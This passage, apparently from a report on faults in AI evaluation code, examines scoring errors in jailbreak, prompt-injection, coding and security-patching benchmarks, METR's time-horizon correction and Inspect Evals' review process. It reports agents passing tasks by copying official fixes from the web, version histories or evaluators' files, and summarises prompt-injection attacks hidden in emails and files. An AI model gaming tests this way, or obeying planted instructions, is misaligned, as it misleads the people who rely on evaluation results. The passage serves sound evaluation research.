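Text matching can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A common way to score jailbreaks is to search the reply for stock phrases of refusal and count the attack as successful if there are none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with two others. One attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models and translated the replies back into English:

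| Scorer | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Judge model with StrongREJECT's criteria | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

Reading the replies explained much of the gap. Of 50 replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal, so the phrase search counted them as successful attacks.

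The 2.7% may also be wrong, because the researchers had not checked their judge model against human labels. No scorer was always the strictest. For an attack that hides the request in a story, the classifier found no successes, while the judge model found 56 in 150.

Even when two evaluators use the same judge's ratings, they can turn them into different scores. The StrongREJECT formula given earlier, from Inspect Evals, takes a plain average of the two ratings. Nguyen and colleagues give the published formula as:

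score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

| Reply | Inspect Evals (0 to 5) | Published formula (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Answer rated 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer rated 4 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Answer rated 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 |

A model that gave a useless answer to every request would get a fifth of the maximum score under the first formula and zero under the second. Converting an average from one scale to the other requires knowing how many replies were refusals. Both versions run normally, so a reviewer would find the difference by comparing the code with the paper. Nguyen and colleagues also found the rescaling step missing from an equation in the thesis behind their own study.

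Reading code is little help when the judge itself is unreliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its combination of judge models passes 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flags 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous. If those rates held for every model, the measured rate of unsafe replies would be:

measured rate = 0.836 × true rate + 0.379 × (1 − true rate)

| True rate | Measured rate |
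|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 51.6% |

A perfectly safe model would appear to fail more than a third of the time, and a real gap of 20 points between two models would appear as only 9. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its rates as precise, and the benchmark grades models by comparing them with a fixed reference. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the judge makes similar errors for every model, which the documentation says may not be the case.

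### Scorers that reject correct answers

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In late 2025, its maintainers at Princeton reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with a different scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and told the maintainers about errors in the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account, gives the scores:

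| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, automatic grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the scaffold, automatic grading | 78% |
| Claude Code, after manual checks | 95% |

Only the last step, a gain of 17 points, came from correcting the grading. The maintainers read the agent's answers and accepted eight that were supported by valid reasoning or differed only by rounding. They also removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before and 42 of 44 after. The net gain is seven passes, although eight answers were regraded, and the account doesn't explain the difference.

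One of the faults came from the statistical rule for grading answers. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run. With three runs, the standard formula gives the mean plus or minus 4.97 standard deviations, so runs of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88 would allow answers from about 0.82 to 0.92. The rule was strictest for the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce. If all three runs give exactly 0.87, the standard deviation is zero, and an agent fails if its machine rounds the last digit differently.

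The maintainers note that such errors were hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%. An agent can lose marks to a strict scorer only on tasks it solves, so the same scorer understates the results of stronger agents by more. If the scorer rejects correct answers on eight of 45 tasks, an agent that solves a fifth of all tasks loses one or two passes on average, while an agent that solves 95% loses between seven and eight, or about 17 percentage points.

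The manual checks covered only one agent's failures. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard still lists the other agents' automatic scores, so the 78% is the figure comparable to theirs. Checking only failures can raise a score but not lower it, because it misses wrong answers that the scorer accepted.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro for both kinds of error. The company had recommended it as the replacement for an older coding benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026. In July, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

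The audit began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The engineers formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis but could use it afterward, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so any broken tasks among them would add to both counts.

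OpenAI describes four faults. Three can make correct work fail: tests that demand details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out a requirement, and instructions that point the model toward the wrong behavior. The fourth is a test that checks too little and lets incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this fourth fault as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents chose it for 4.1%. It may be easier to miss because it leaves no suspicious failures behind.

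The audit does not rescore any model, but its figures can be used to put bounds on a corrected score. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. If OpenAI removed all 249 broken tasks, that model's score could be anything from 70% to 100%.

Tests that are too strict should have prevented many of those 105 passes. Lenient tests may explain some, and in others a model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original solution. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' version histories, which had already led Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, to drop SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

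### Scorers that accept wrong answers

Benchmarks for repairing security flaws often test a repair only by checking whether the input that used to crash the program still crashes it. An agent can pass by blocking that input without repairing the underlying fault. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects and scored each repair twice, once with the crashing input and once with the tests the project's developers wrote for their fix.

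One bug was in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that produces a list of numbers. Calling it with the number 9.9 and an empty list crashed the program. The developers corrected how the function distinguishes numbers from text. Another possible patch makes the function reject any questionable input with an error. This patch stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it fails the developers' new test and rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

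| Model | Passed the crash test | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed the developers' tests. Running this second check exposed the faulty patches without anyone having to read them. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 security flaws that relies on a single crashing input, and likewise warns that stopping the crash does not prove a patch is correct.

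The developers' tests are not a perfect standard. OpenAI points out that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions, and this was one of the main faults in SWE-bench Pro. Le and colleagues therefore treat the lower rate as a minimum. The share of Opus 4.7's repairs that are sound probably lies between 61% and 90%, and people would have to read the 33 disputed patches to find out where.

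In tests of prompt injection, a lenient scorer makes models look more vulnerable. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined an unnamed benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a file or a database. The scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. The user's own task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried the database for the user could count as compromised.

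Shaw found the fault by reading the source code alongside the data, then scored 258 recorded attack runs under both rules. Counting any use of the tool as a successful attack gave 56 successes (21.7%), while checking what the agent did with the tool left 3 (1.2%).

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a related fault in Agent Security Bench while using it to test a defense. At each step, the benchmark added the attacker's tool to the agent's short list of tools, even if the agent had not chosen it, and counted any use of it as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose from the full list, which still included the attackers' tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Their correction changes the test as well as the scoring. The original design could still be reasonable for studying agents with a malicious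 tool already installed, but its success rate does not measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

### Faults in the setup that count against the model

Runs can also go wrong even when the harness scores them correctly. In the benchmark that Shaw examined, all the tasks shared a small set of emails and files and one database table. As a result, many harmless tasks asked for files that did not exist. The scorer counted the resulting failures as "false rejections", meaning cases where a defense blocked legitimate work. One model, Gemma 4 12B, had a false rejection rate of 100% and appeared unable to use tools, but it used them correctly in all ten simple tasks that Shaw gave it in a working environment. Across 282 recorded runs of harmless tasks, separating out such failures lowered the false rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

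A reader could have suspected the fault from the results alone, because the benchmark reported false rejections even for agents that had no defense to reject anything. By the same reasoning, Shaw's replacement harness still has a problem, since it reports false rejection rates of 7.7% and 8.3% for two models without any defense.

The old harness also failed to deliver most of its attacks. It planted the attacker's text only if a description of where to put it matched one of four exact phrases, and otherwise continued without reporting an error. 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the harness still counted them as trials. The agent often received one crude default attack instead. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 62.8% in the old harness and 0% in Shaw's, where the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never obeyed it. Shaw had corrected several faults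 at once, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from each correction. Shaw warns that the 0% does not show that the model is safe, because the attacks were not adapted to it. In a harness with no default attack, the same delivery fault would have made every model look safer than it was.

An attack can also make the agent's assigned task impossible. In AgentDojo, another prompt injection benchmark, some attacks overwrote information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill to be paid. Some scoring rules were also too rigid. One task asked the agent to send a summary to a colleague, and the agent failed if the colleague received two messages, even if one was the correct summary. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found these faults while testing their defense. After they corrected both kinds, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to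 72.2%.

A harness can mark a correct repair as failed because the agent wrote its own tests. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly repaired a flaw in a web framework and then, as instructed, added tests to the project's test file. The evaluator's tests changed the same lines of that file. The version control program could not merge the two sets of changes, so the harness recorded a failed repair. Reading the agent's transcript and the evaluator's changes revealed the cause. In one full run, such conflicts affected about 32% of the tasks, though some of those repairs may have been incorrect anyway. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the evaluator's tests.

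The same study had another fault, which did not show up in the transcripts. Claude Code, the agent program, sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The researchers' system was not set up to reach that model, so each check timed out after about two minutes and the command was then allowed. An agent that ran 30 commands would lose an hour, and one that ran out of time would look incapable of the repair. The researchers noticed that runs took far longer than the same commands did by hand, and found the cause in the log of model requests. They give no corrected score, but the delay would have hurt agents most on large projects, where they run the most commands.

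### Answers within the model's reach

When a benchmark uses old bugs from public projects, the solution to each task already exists somewhere. Le and colleagues found three ways for an agent to reach it, all by reading transcripts:

| Where the answer was | What the agent did | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| On the web | Searched for the bug and downloaded the official fix | Block network access |
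| In the project's version history | Looked up an earlier related bug and found the same change | Replace the history with a single starting version |
| In the evaluator's settings file | Followed it to the official fix and copied it | Keep the evaluator's files where the agent cannot read them |

The agent passed all three tasks, and a scorer that checks only the final code can't distinguish these repairs from original ones. Removing the agent's web search tool isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can use them to download a page. The effect on a whole benchmark can be large. In Cursor's test of SWE-bench Pro, blocking access to the web and the version history lowered one model's score by 14 points.

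These gaps are common. Of 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six supply the full version history, and none itself blocks network access. Some of the 13 were designed for older repair tools that could not search, and became vulnerable only when researchers began to use them with agents.

Cutting off the internet can also make a test unrealistic, since human programmers look things up. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites. CAISI also found that some of its instructions were unclear. One told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although the evaluators considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. Agents that followed this rule literally were at a disadvantage to agents that ignored it. The new rule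 lets agents download the source code but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

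## Faults in analysis scripts: the METR time horizon correction

An analysis script can produce a wrong figure even if the scorer marks every answer correctly. One well-documented case comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR publishes a chart of "time horizons", which AI researchers and investors follow obsessively, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the script behind the chart. The correction lowered the main figures for recent models by up to 20%.

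### From passes and failures to hours

METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also pays skilled people to do the tasks and times how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean would be. If nobody finished the task, METR estimates its length.

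A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

At the time of the correction, METR used 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model tries every task several times, and a scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The analysis script then fits a curve for each model. A March 2026 note from METR gives the formula, which can be written as:

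probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that the script fits to each model's results. The fitted values should make the recorded passes and failures as probable as possible, with less weight given to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

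The same two numbers give the 80% horizon. For the probability to be 0.8, (t / h)^β has to be 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If β is 0.55, it is about 58 minutes, so a slope that is 8% lower cuts the 80% horizon by almost a fifth. The first example is close to METR's corrected figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026. Those figures were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

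### The penalty that flattened the curves

Before the correction, the script did not look for the best-fitting curve. It looked for the values of h and β that gave the highest result for:

C × (fit to the results) − β²

The fit is the weighted log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the recorded results more probable. METR had set C to 10. Subtracting β² penalizes steep curves, so the script produced a flatter curve with a slightly worse fit. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it deliberately, for example to stop a small dataset from producing extreme estimates.

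The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Because the penalty does not involve h, the script still positions the curve so that the average predicted success rate equals the average observed rate. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of them are shorter than its h. A flatter curve predicts too few passes on those tasks, so the script moves the curve toward longer tasks, which raises h. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than h. A flatter curve predicts too many passes on them, so the script moves the curve toward shorter tasks, which lowers h.

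Flattening also widens the gap between the 80% and 50% points, which generally lowered the 80% horizon even where h rose. An invented example with four tasks, lasting 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, shows both effects. Suppose the success rates of two models lie exactly on curves with a β of 0.6, and the script then has to use 0.55 instead:

| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 12 hours | 13.6 hours |
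| Strong model, 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 5 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |

The real effect on Opus 4.6 was similar. METR first estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate had fallen by 17% and the top of the interval by about a third.

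METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the fit. The penalty is still in the code because raising C was simpler than removing it, but it no longer has any practical effect. METR also added a dated entry about the correction to its results page, which helps others who republish its figures. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it repeats any mistakes in them.

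### Telling a mistake from a choice

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its results depended on other decisions in the analysis. The METR note compares the corrected curve with 11 alternatives and also tries changes to the data. Its figures give these 50% horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 12.0 hours |
| Tasks longer than 8 hours treated as 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
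| The same slope for every model | 8.4 hours |
| Rough adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

All of these figures, including the mistaken one, lie within the corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR staff had warned readers about this uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimates for most other models were less sensitive than the one for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

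The size of the change does not show whether an analysis contains a mistake. A better test is whether the researchers can give a reason for what the script does. METR chose its simple two-parameter curve deliberately, though others can disagree with its reasons. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that it wanted a method people could easily understand, that it had too few tasks to fit a much more complicated curve, and that the analysis already required about 300,000 fits.

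METR had no such reason to pull every slope toward zero. Pulling the slopes toward their average would have made more sense, since it assumes only that models resemble each other. When METR tried this, its predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where every model has the same slope. The shared-slope version had the lowest prediction error of all the curves METR tested, and it would lower the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 30%, more than correcting the mistake did.

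A deliberate choice can also have unwanted effects. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The original curve had to be fairly flat to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the script fitted a steeper curve, which crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The code did what METR intended in both cases, but the 50% horizon can fall when a model's record improves, which matters to anyone who uses it to rank models.

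The choice of tasks has an even larger effect. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to the Inspect harness, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of these changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs. The collection still had few long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take 8 hours or more. In November 2026, METR released an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

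### Whether a line-by-line review would have caught it

METR does not say in its note who noticed the mistake. A careful reader of the script could have found the penalty, but might well have accepted it. Regularization is so common that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies it to logistic regression by default. Comparing the code with METR's results page would not have shown that the penalty was a mistake either, because METR describes the method there as fitting a logistic curve, which is true with or without the penalty.

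The reader would also have had to work out whether a C of 10 made the penalty strong or weak, which depends on the task weights. If the weights add up to 1, the penalty noticeably flattens the curve. If each of the 228 tasks has a weight of 1, the fit counts 228 times as much and the same penalty has almost no effect. The code that sets the weights may be in a different file from the code that fits the curve.

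Rerunning the script without the penalty would have shown the penalty's effect directly, although that effect would have looked less worrying in 2025. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, METR's Beth Barnes explains that the penalty had little effect while METR had plenty of informative data, but began to matter when models could do most of the tasks. The 80% horizons of earlier models had changed more than their 50% horizons, so a reviewer who compared both might have noticed the problem sooner, but METR had added the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

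Barnes concludes that researchers should always graph their data. That is good advice, but a graph might not have exposed this mistake. In the four-task example, the strong model's two curves differ by at most about 2 percentage points on any task, which is hard to see, but their 50% horizons differ by more than an hour and a half.

A test with a known answer would have been more reliable. The reviewer could give the script the strong model's four success rates, which lie exactly on a curve with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. A correct script returns those two numbers. A script whose penalty affects the fit returns a lower β and a longer 50% horizon, so the reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing why.

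### What outsiders did with the public code and data

METR has published its analysis code since its first time horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The code and data have allowed many people to test METR's conclusions without paying to run the models again, but publishing the code did not guarantee that someone would catch the penalty quickly.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), is the most thorough reanalysis. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they confirmed that giving every model the same slope improves predictions, outperforming METR's original method on 11 of their 12 measures. Dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length improved the predictions further.

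Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. They conclude that raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two increases look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

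Other reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* fits a different kind of curve and also finds a doubling time of roughly 4 months.

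Changing the definition of a time horizon can matter much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. Under that definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The two horizons measure different things, so this difference does not show that METR's script is wrong.

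Outsiders make mistakes too, and public discussion can correct them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then refer either to a task of typical difficulty or to a random task of a given length. The random version is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. The post said that METR's method roughly computes the typical version and therefore overstates what models can do.

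METR staff replied that their curve uses every task of a given length, both easy and hard, which brings it closer to the random version. The post's author agreed that the original description was wrong. The numbers still didn't match. For the newest model in the analysis at the time, the post gave 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

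A statistician who works with METR offered a possible explanation. METR measured some task lengths by timing people and estimated others, and the estimates are less accurate. The post treated both kinds alike, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty and so shortens the 80% horizon. A column in METR's data file separates the two kinds, but the statistician admitted that its name was not especially clear. A sentence documenting the column might have prevented the problem.

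Public data also shows that some of the estimates are based on little evidence. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's task list to point out that only 14 tasks took between 1 and 4 hours, the range of the best models' horizons during 2025.

METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, so outsiders can rerun the analysis but cannot inspect most of the tasks or how METR scored them. The public data includes only an average human time for each task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more detail to test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

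### Common faults in other analysis scripts

Many analysis scripts treat repeated attempts at one task as independent evidence. Suppose a model tries 50 tasks 8 times each and passes half of the 400 attempts. Such a script will report 50%, plus or minus 5 points. But if the model always passes 25 of the tasks and always fails the other 25, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks. The margin should be about 14 points, the same as for one attempt at each task.

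METR's data is close to this extreme. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but the real share was 83%. METR allows for this in its confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. A reviewer can quickly check any script by averaging the attempts for each task and calculating the margin of error from those averages.

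Scripts can also lose data without warning. By default, merging two tables in pandas keeps only the rows that match. If a task is named `task_7` in one file and `task-7` in the other, the merge drops all of its runs. Printing the number of runs before and after each step reveals the loss.

The effect of leaving out data needs checking even when researchers disclose it. METR calculates a task's length only from the people who finished it. Those who failed would probably have needed longer, so ignoring them makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, a larger change than the penalty made to any recent model's 50% horizon.

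Another fault makes real differences between models look like noise. Two models usually attempt the same tasks, so a script should compare them task by task. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. A passes 12 tasks that B fails, B passes 2 that A fails, and they get the same result on the other 86. If the script treats the two scores as independent, the difference is 10 points, plus or minus 14, which could easily be chance. Comparing the results task by task narrows the margin to plus or minus 7, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

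Readers make the same error when they compare models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap on a chart. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues from such an overlap that METR's test cannot separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model released 15 months later. The intervals are wide largely because they account for the different tasks METR might have chosen, and much of that uncertainty cancels out when both models attempt the same tasks.

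METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in its old harness and in Inspect. The model's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old harness (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes in Inspect (interval 2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlap heavily, but when METR paired the scores by task, it found that GPT-4o had done significantly better in the old harness.

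## How people review evaluation code

METR published its script, but publishing code does not make anyone responsible for checking it. Inspect Evals tried to assign that responsibility for benchmarks. UK AISI launched the collection in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, the London organization that managed it, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire complained that each organization kept its own versions of benchmarks, which duplicated work and led to a lack of peer review. The project gradually built a thorough review process, but stopped applying it to new evaluations in May 2026.

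### From a plan to accepted code

Volunteers did part of the work in five-week groups, each with five to ten engineers and one project manager. A volunteer took a published benchmark and rebuilt it for Inspect. Abbas and colleagues describe the checks as they stood in 2025:

1. Before writing code, the volunteer wrote a development plan that covered the benchmark's scope, its scoring and how to verify the result. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed it.
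2. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's code on part of the data.
3. Unit tests checked custom tools and scorers, and a server ran the tests automatically.
4. Someone ran the whole evaluation from end to end to see that it finished.
5. A person read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks, and to look for broken tools and for models that passed by cheating.
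6. The volunteer compared strong models' scores with the reference implementation, usually the original authors' code, and investigated any gap of more than 5%.

The plan is the least common of these steps, but it can catch problems the others miss. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* asks contributors how they will verify each part, for instance by recomputing a few scores by hand and testing ties, invalid answers and partial credit. It also asks them to log each design decision with the reason and the likely effect on results. In the jailbreak example, the author would have had to write down "timeouts count as refusals", and a reviewer could have objected before anyone paid for a run. However, the log only helps with decisions the author notices making.

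The Inspect Evals coding rules also recommend a simple test of the scorer using a "gold solver", a stand-in for the model that submits the known correct answers. If it scores less than 100%, something is broken between the dataset and the scorer. But because a gold solver submits answers in exactly the form the scorer expects, this test would not catch a scorer that rejects a correct answer with an extra space or a different last digit. Under the same rules, programs should be allowed to crash on unexpected errors, because a crash is better than a broken program that keeps running.

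### The Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard

Inspect Evals took its testing rules from UK AISI's autonomous systems team, which had written down what outside developers must deliver before it would accept a new evaluation. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, separate requirements from recommendations:

| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Fully automatic, with no grading by hand | A pass-or-fail result, and judge models only for comparing an answer with a known correct one |
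| Tests | Unit tests for custom tools and scorers, and tests that outside data still loads | A test of a complete run with simulated model replies |
| Evidence that it works | A log of a strong model or a person completing at least one task, or one per category, and a manual check of a strong model's logs for errors | Advice from an expert on how they would do the task |
| Setup | The team's template and its automatic format checks | Pinned versions, few extra packages, fixed copies of websites that may change |

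Once the tests pass, the developer invites a UK AISI reviewer into a private copy of the repository. If the reviewer approves, the team adds the evaluation to its own collection.

Black and colleagues discourage asking a judge model to rate replies on a numerical scale, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. This recommendation is stricter than common practice. StrongREJECT, for example, has a model rate replies on two five-point scales.

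The required evidence is rather weak, because one completed task shows that the tools and scorer can work but not much about how often they fail. CORE-Bench would easily have met this requirement, since Claude Code with Opus 4.5 passed 35 of its 45 tasks while the scorer was still rejecting correct answers on others. The standard also has no step for comparing scores with another implementation, presumably because the team expected new evaluations with no earlier version. Inspect Evals needed such a step because its volunteers were rebuilding published work.

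### What a match within 5% can confirm

Abbas and colleagues write the tolerance as "+/-5% deviation" without saying whether it is absolute or relative. If the reference score is 20%, an absolute tolerance accepts scores from 15% to 25%, while a relative one accepts only 19% to 21%. The project's report template, in Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report*, lists a score of 0.600 against a reference of 0.580 as a gap of +0.020. That is an absolute difference, but the template dates from 2026, and the earlier rule may have meant something else.

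Under either reading, few contributors could afford to test the match properly. The project told them to run the whole dataset when feasible, but they often used a random subset, with a maximum of $100 or 10% to 20% of the data. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it varies by chance, depends on the true accuracy p and the number of questions n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

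At 50% accuracy and 100 questions, this is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The random error is then as large as the tolerance. Suppose that the reference score is exactly 50% and the rule allows 5 points either way:

| Questions | Standard error | Chance that a perfect copy fails | Chance that a copy with a true score of 40% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 27% | 18% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4% | 2% |
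| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

With 100 questions, a perfect copy fails more than a quarter of the time, and a copy with a bug that lowers its score by ten points passes almost a fifth of the time. Many subsets have fewer than 100 questions. For a benchmark of about 300 prompts, roughly the size of StrongREJECT, a 10% to 20% subset has 30 to 60 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 to 9 points for pass-or-fail scores near 50%.

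Inspect Evals also advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, which means differences of up to 10 points at 100 questions. Larger samples would not expose every fault, because one that moves the score by three points is within the tolerance at any sample size.

A match can also come from a bug that both implementations share. The methodology guide invites contributors to adapt code from existing implementations, with attribution. A volunteer who copies the original scorer also copies any bug in it, so the two scores will agree even when both are wrong.

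Rare faults are also easy to miss in a subset. If a fault affects 1% of tasks, a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected task about 63% of the time, and a sample of 20 only about 18% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, someone still has to notice the fault in the log.

Contributors can compare two implementations much more precisely for the same money by matching results question by question. Suppose both implementations answer the same 100 questions and disagree on six, three in each direction. Under the formula that Abbas and colleagues give for paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. Running both scorers on one set of saved replies is better still, because the model's randomness no longer affects the comparison and every disagreement is a specific case that someone can read. This tests only the scorer, so the prompts and tools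 need a separate check.

By early 2026 the budget for evaluation runs had shrunk. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, which contains instructions for contributors' coding agents, calls for running three models from at least two companies, each on the full dataset or $5 worth of questions, whichever is cheaper. It says that fewer than 20 questions are too few for a meaningful result. With 20 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

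### Why Inspect Evals stopped reviewing new evaluations

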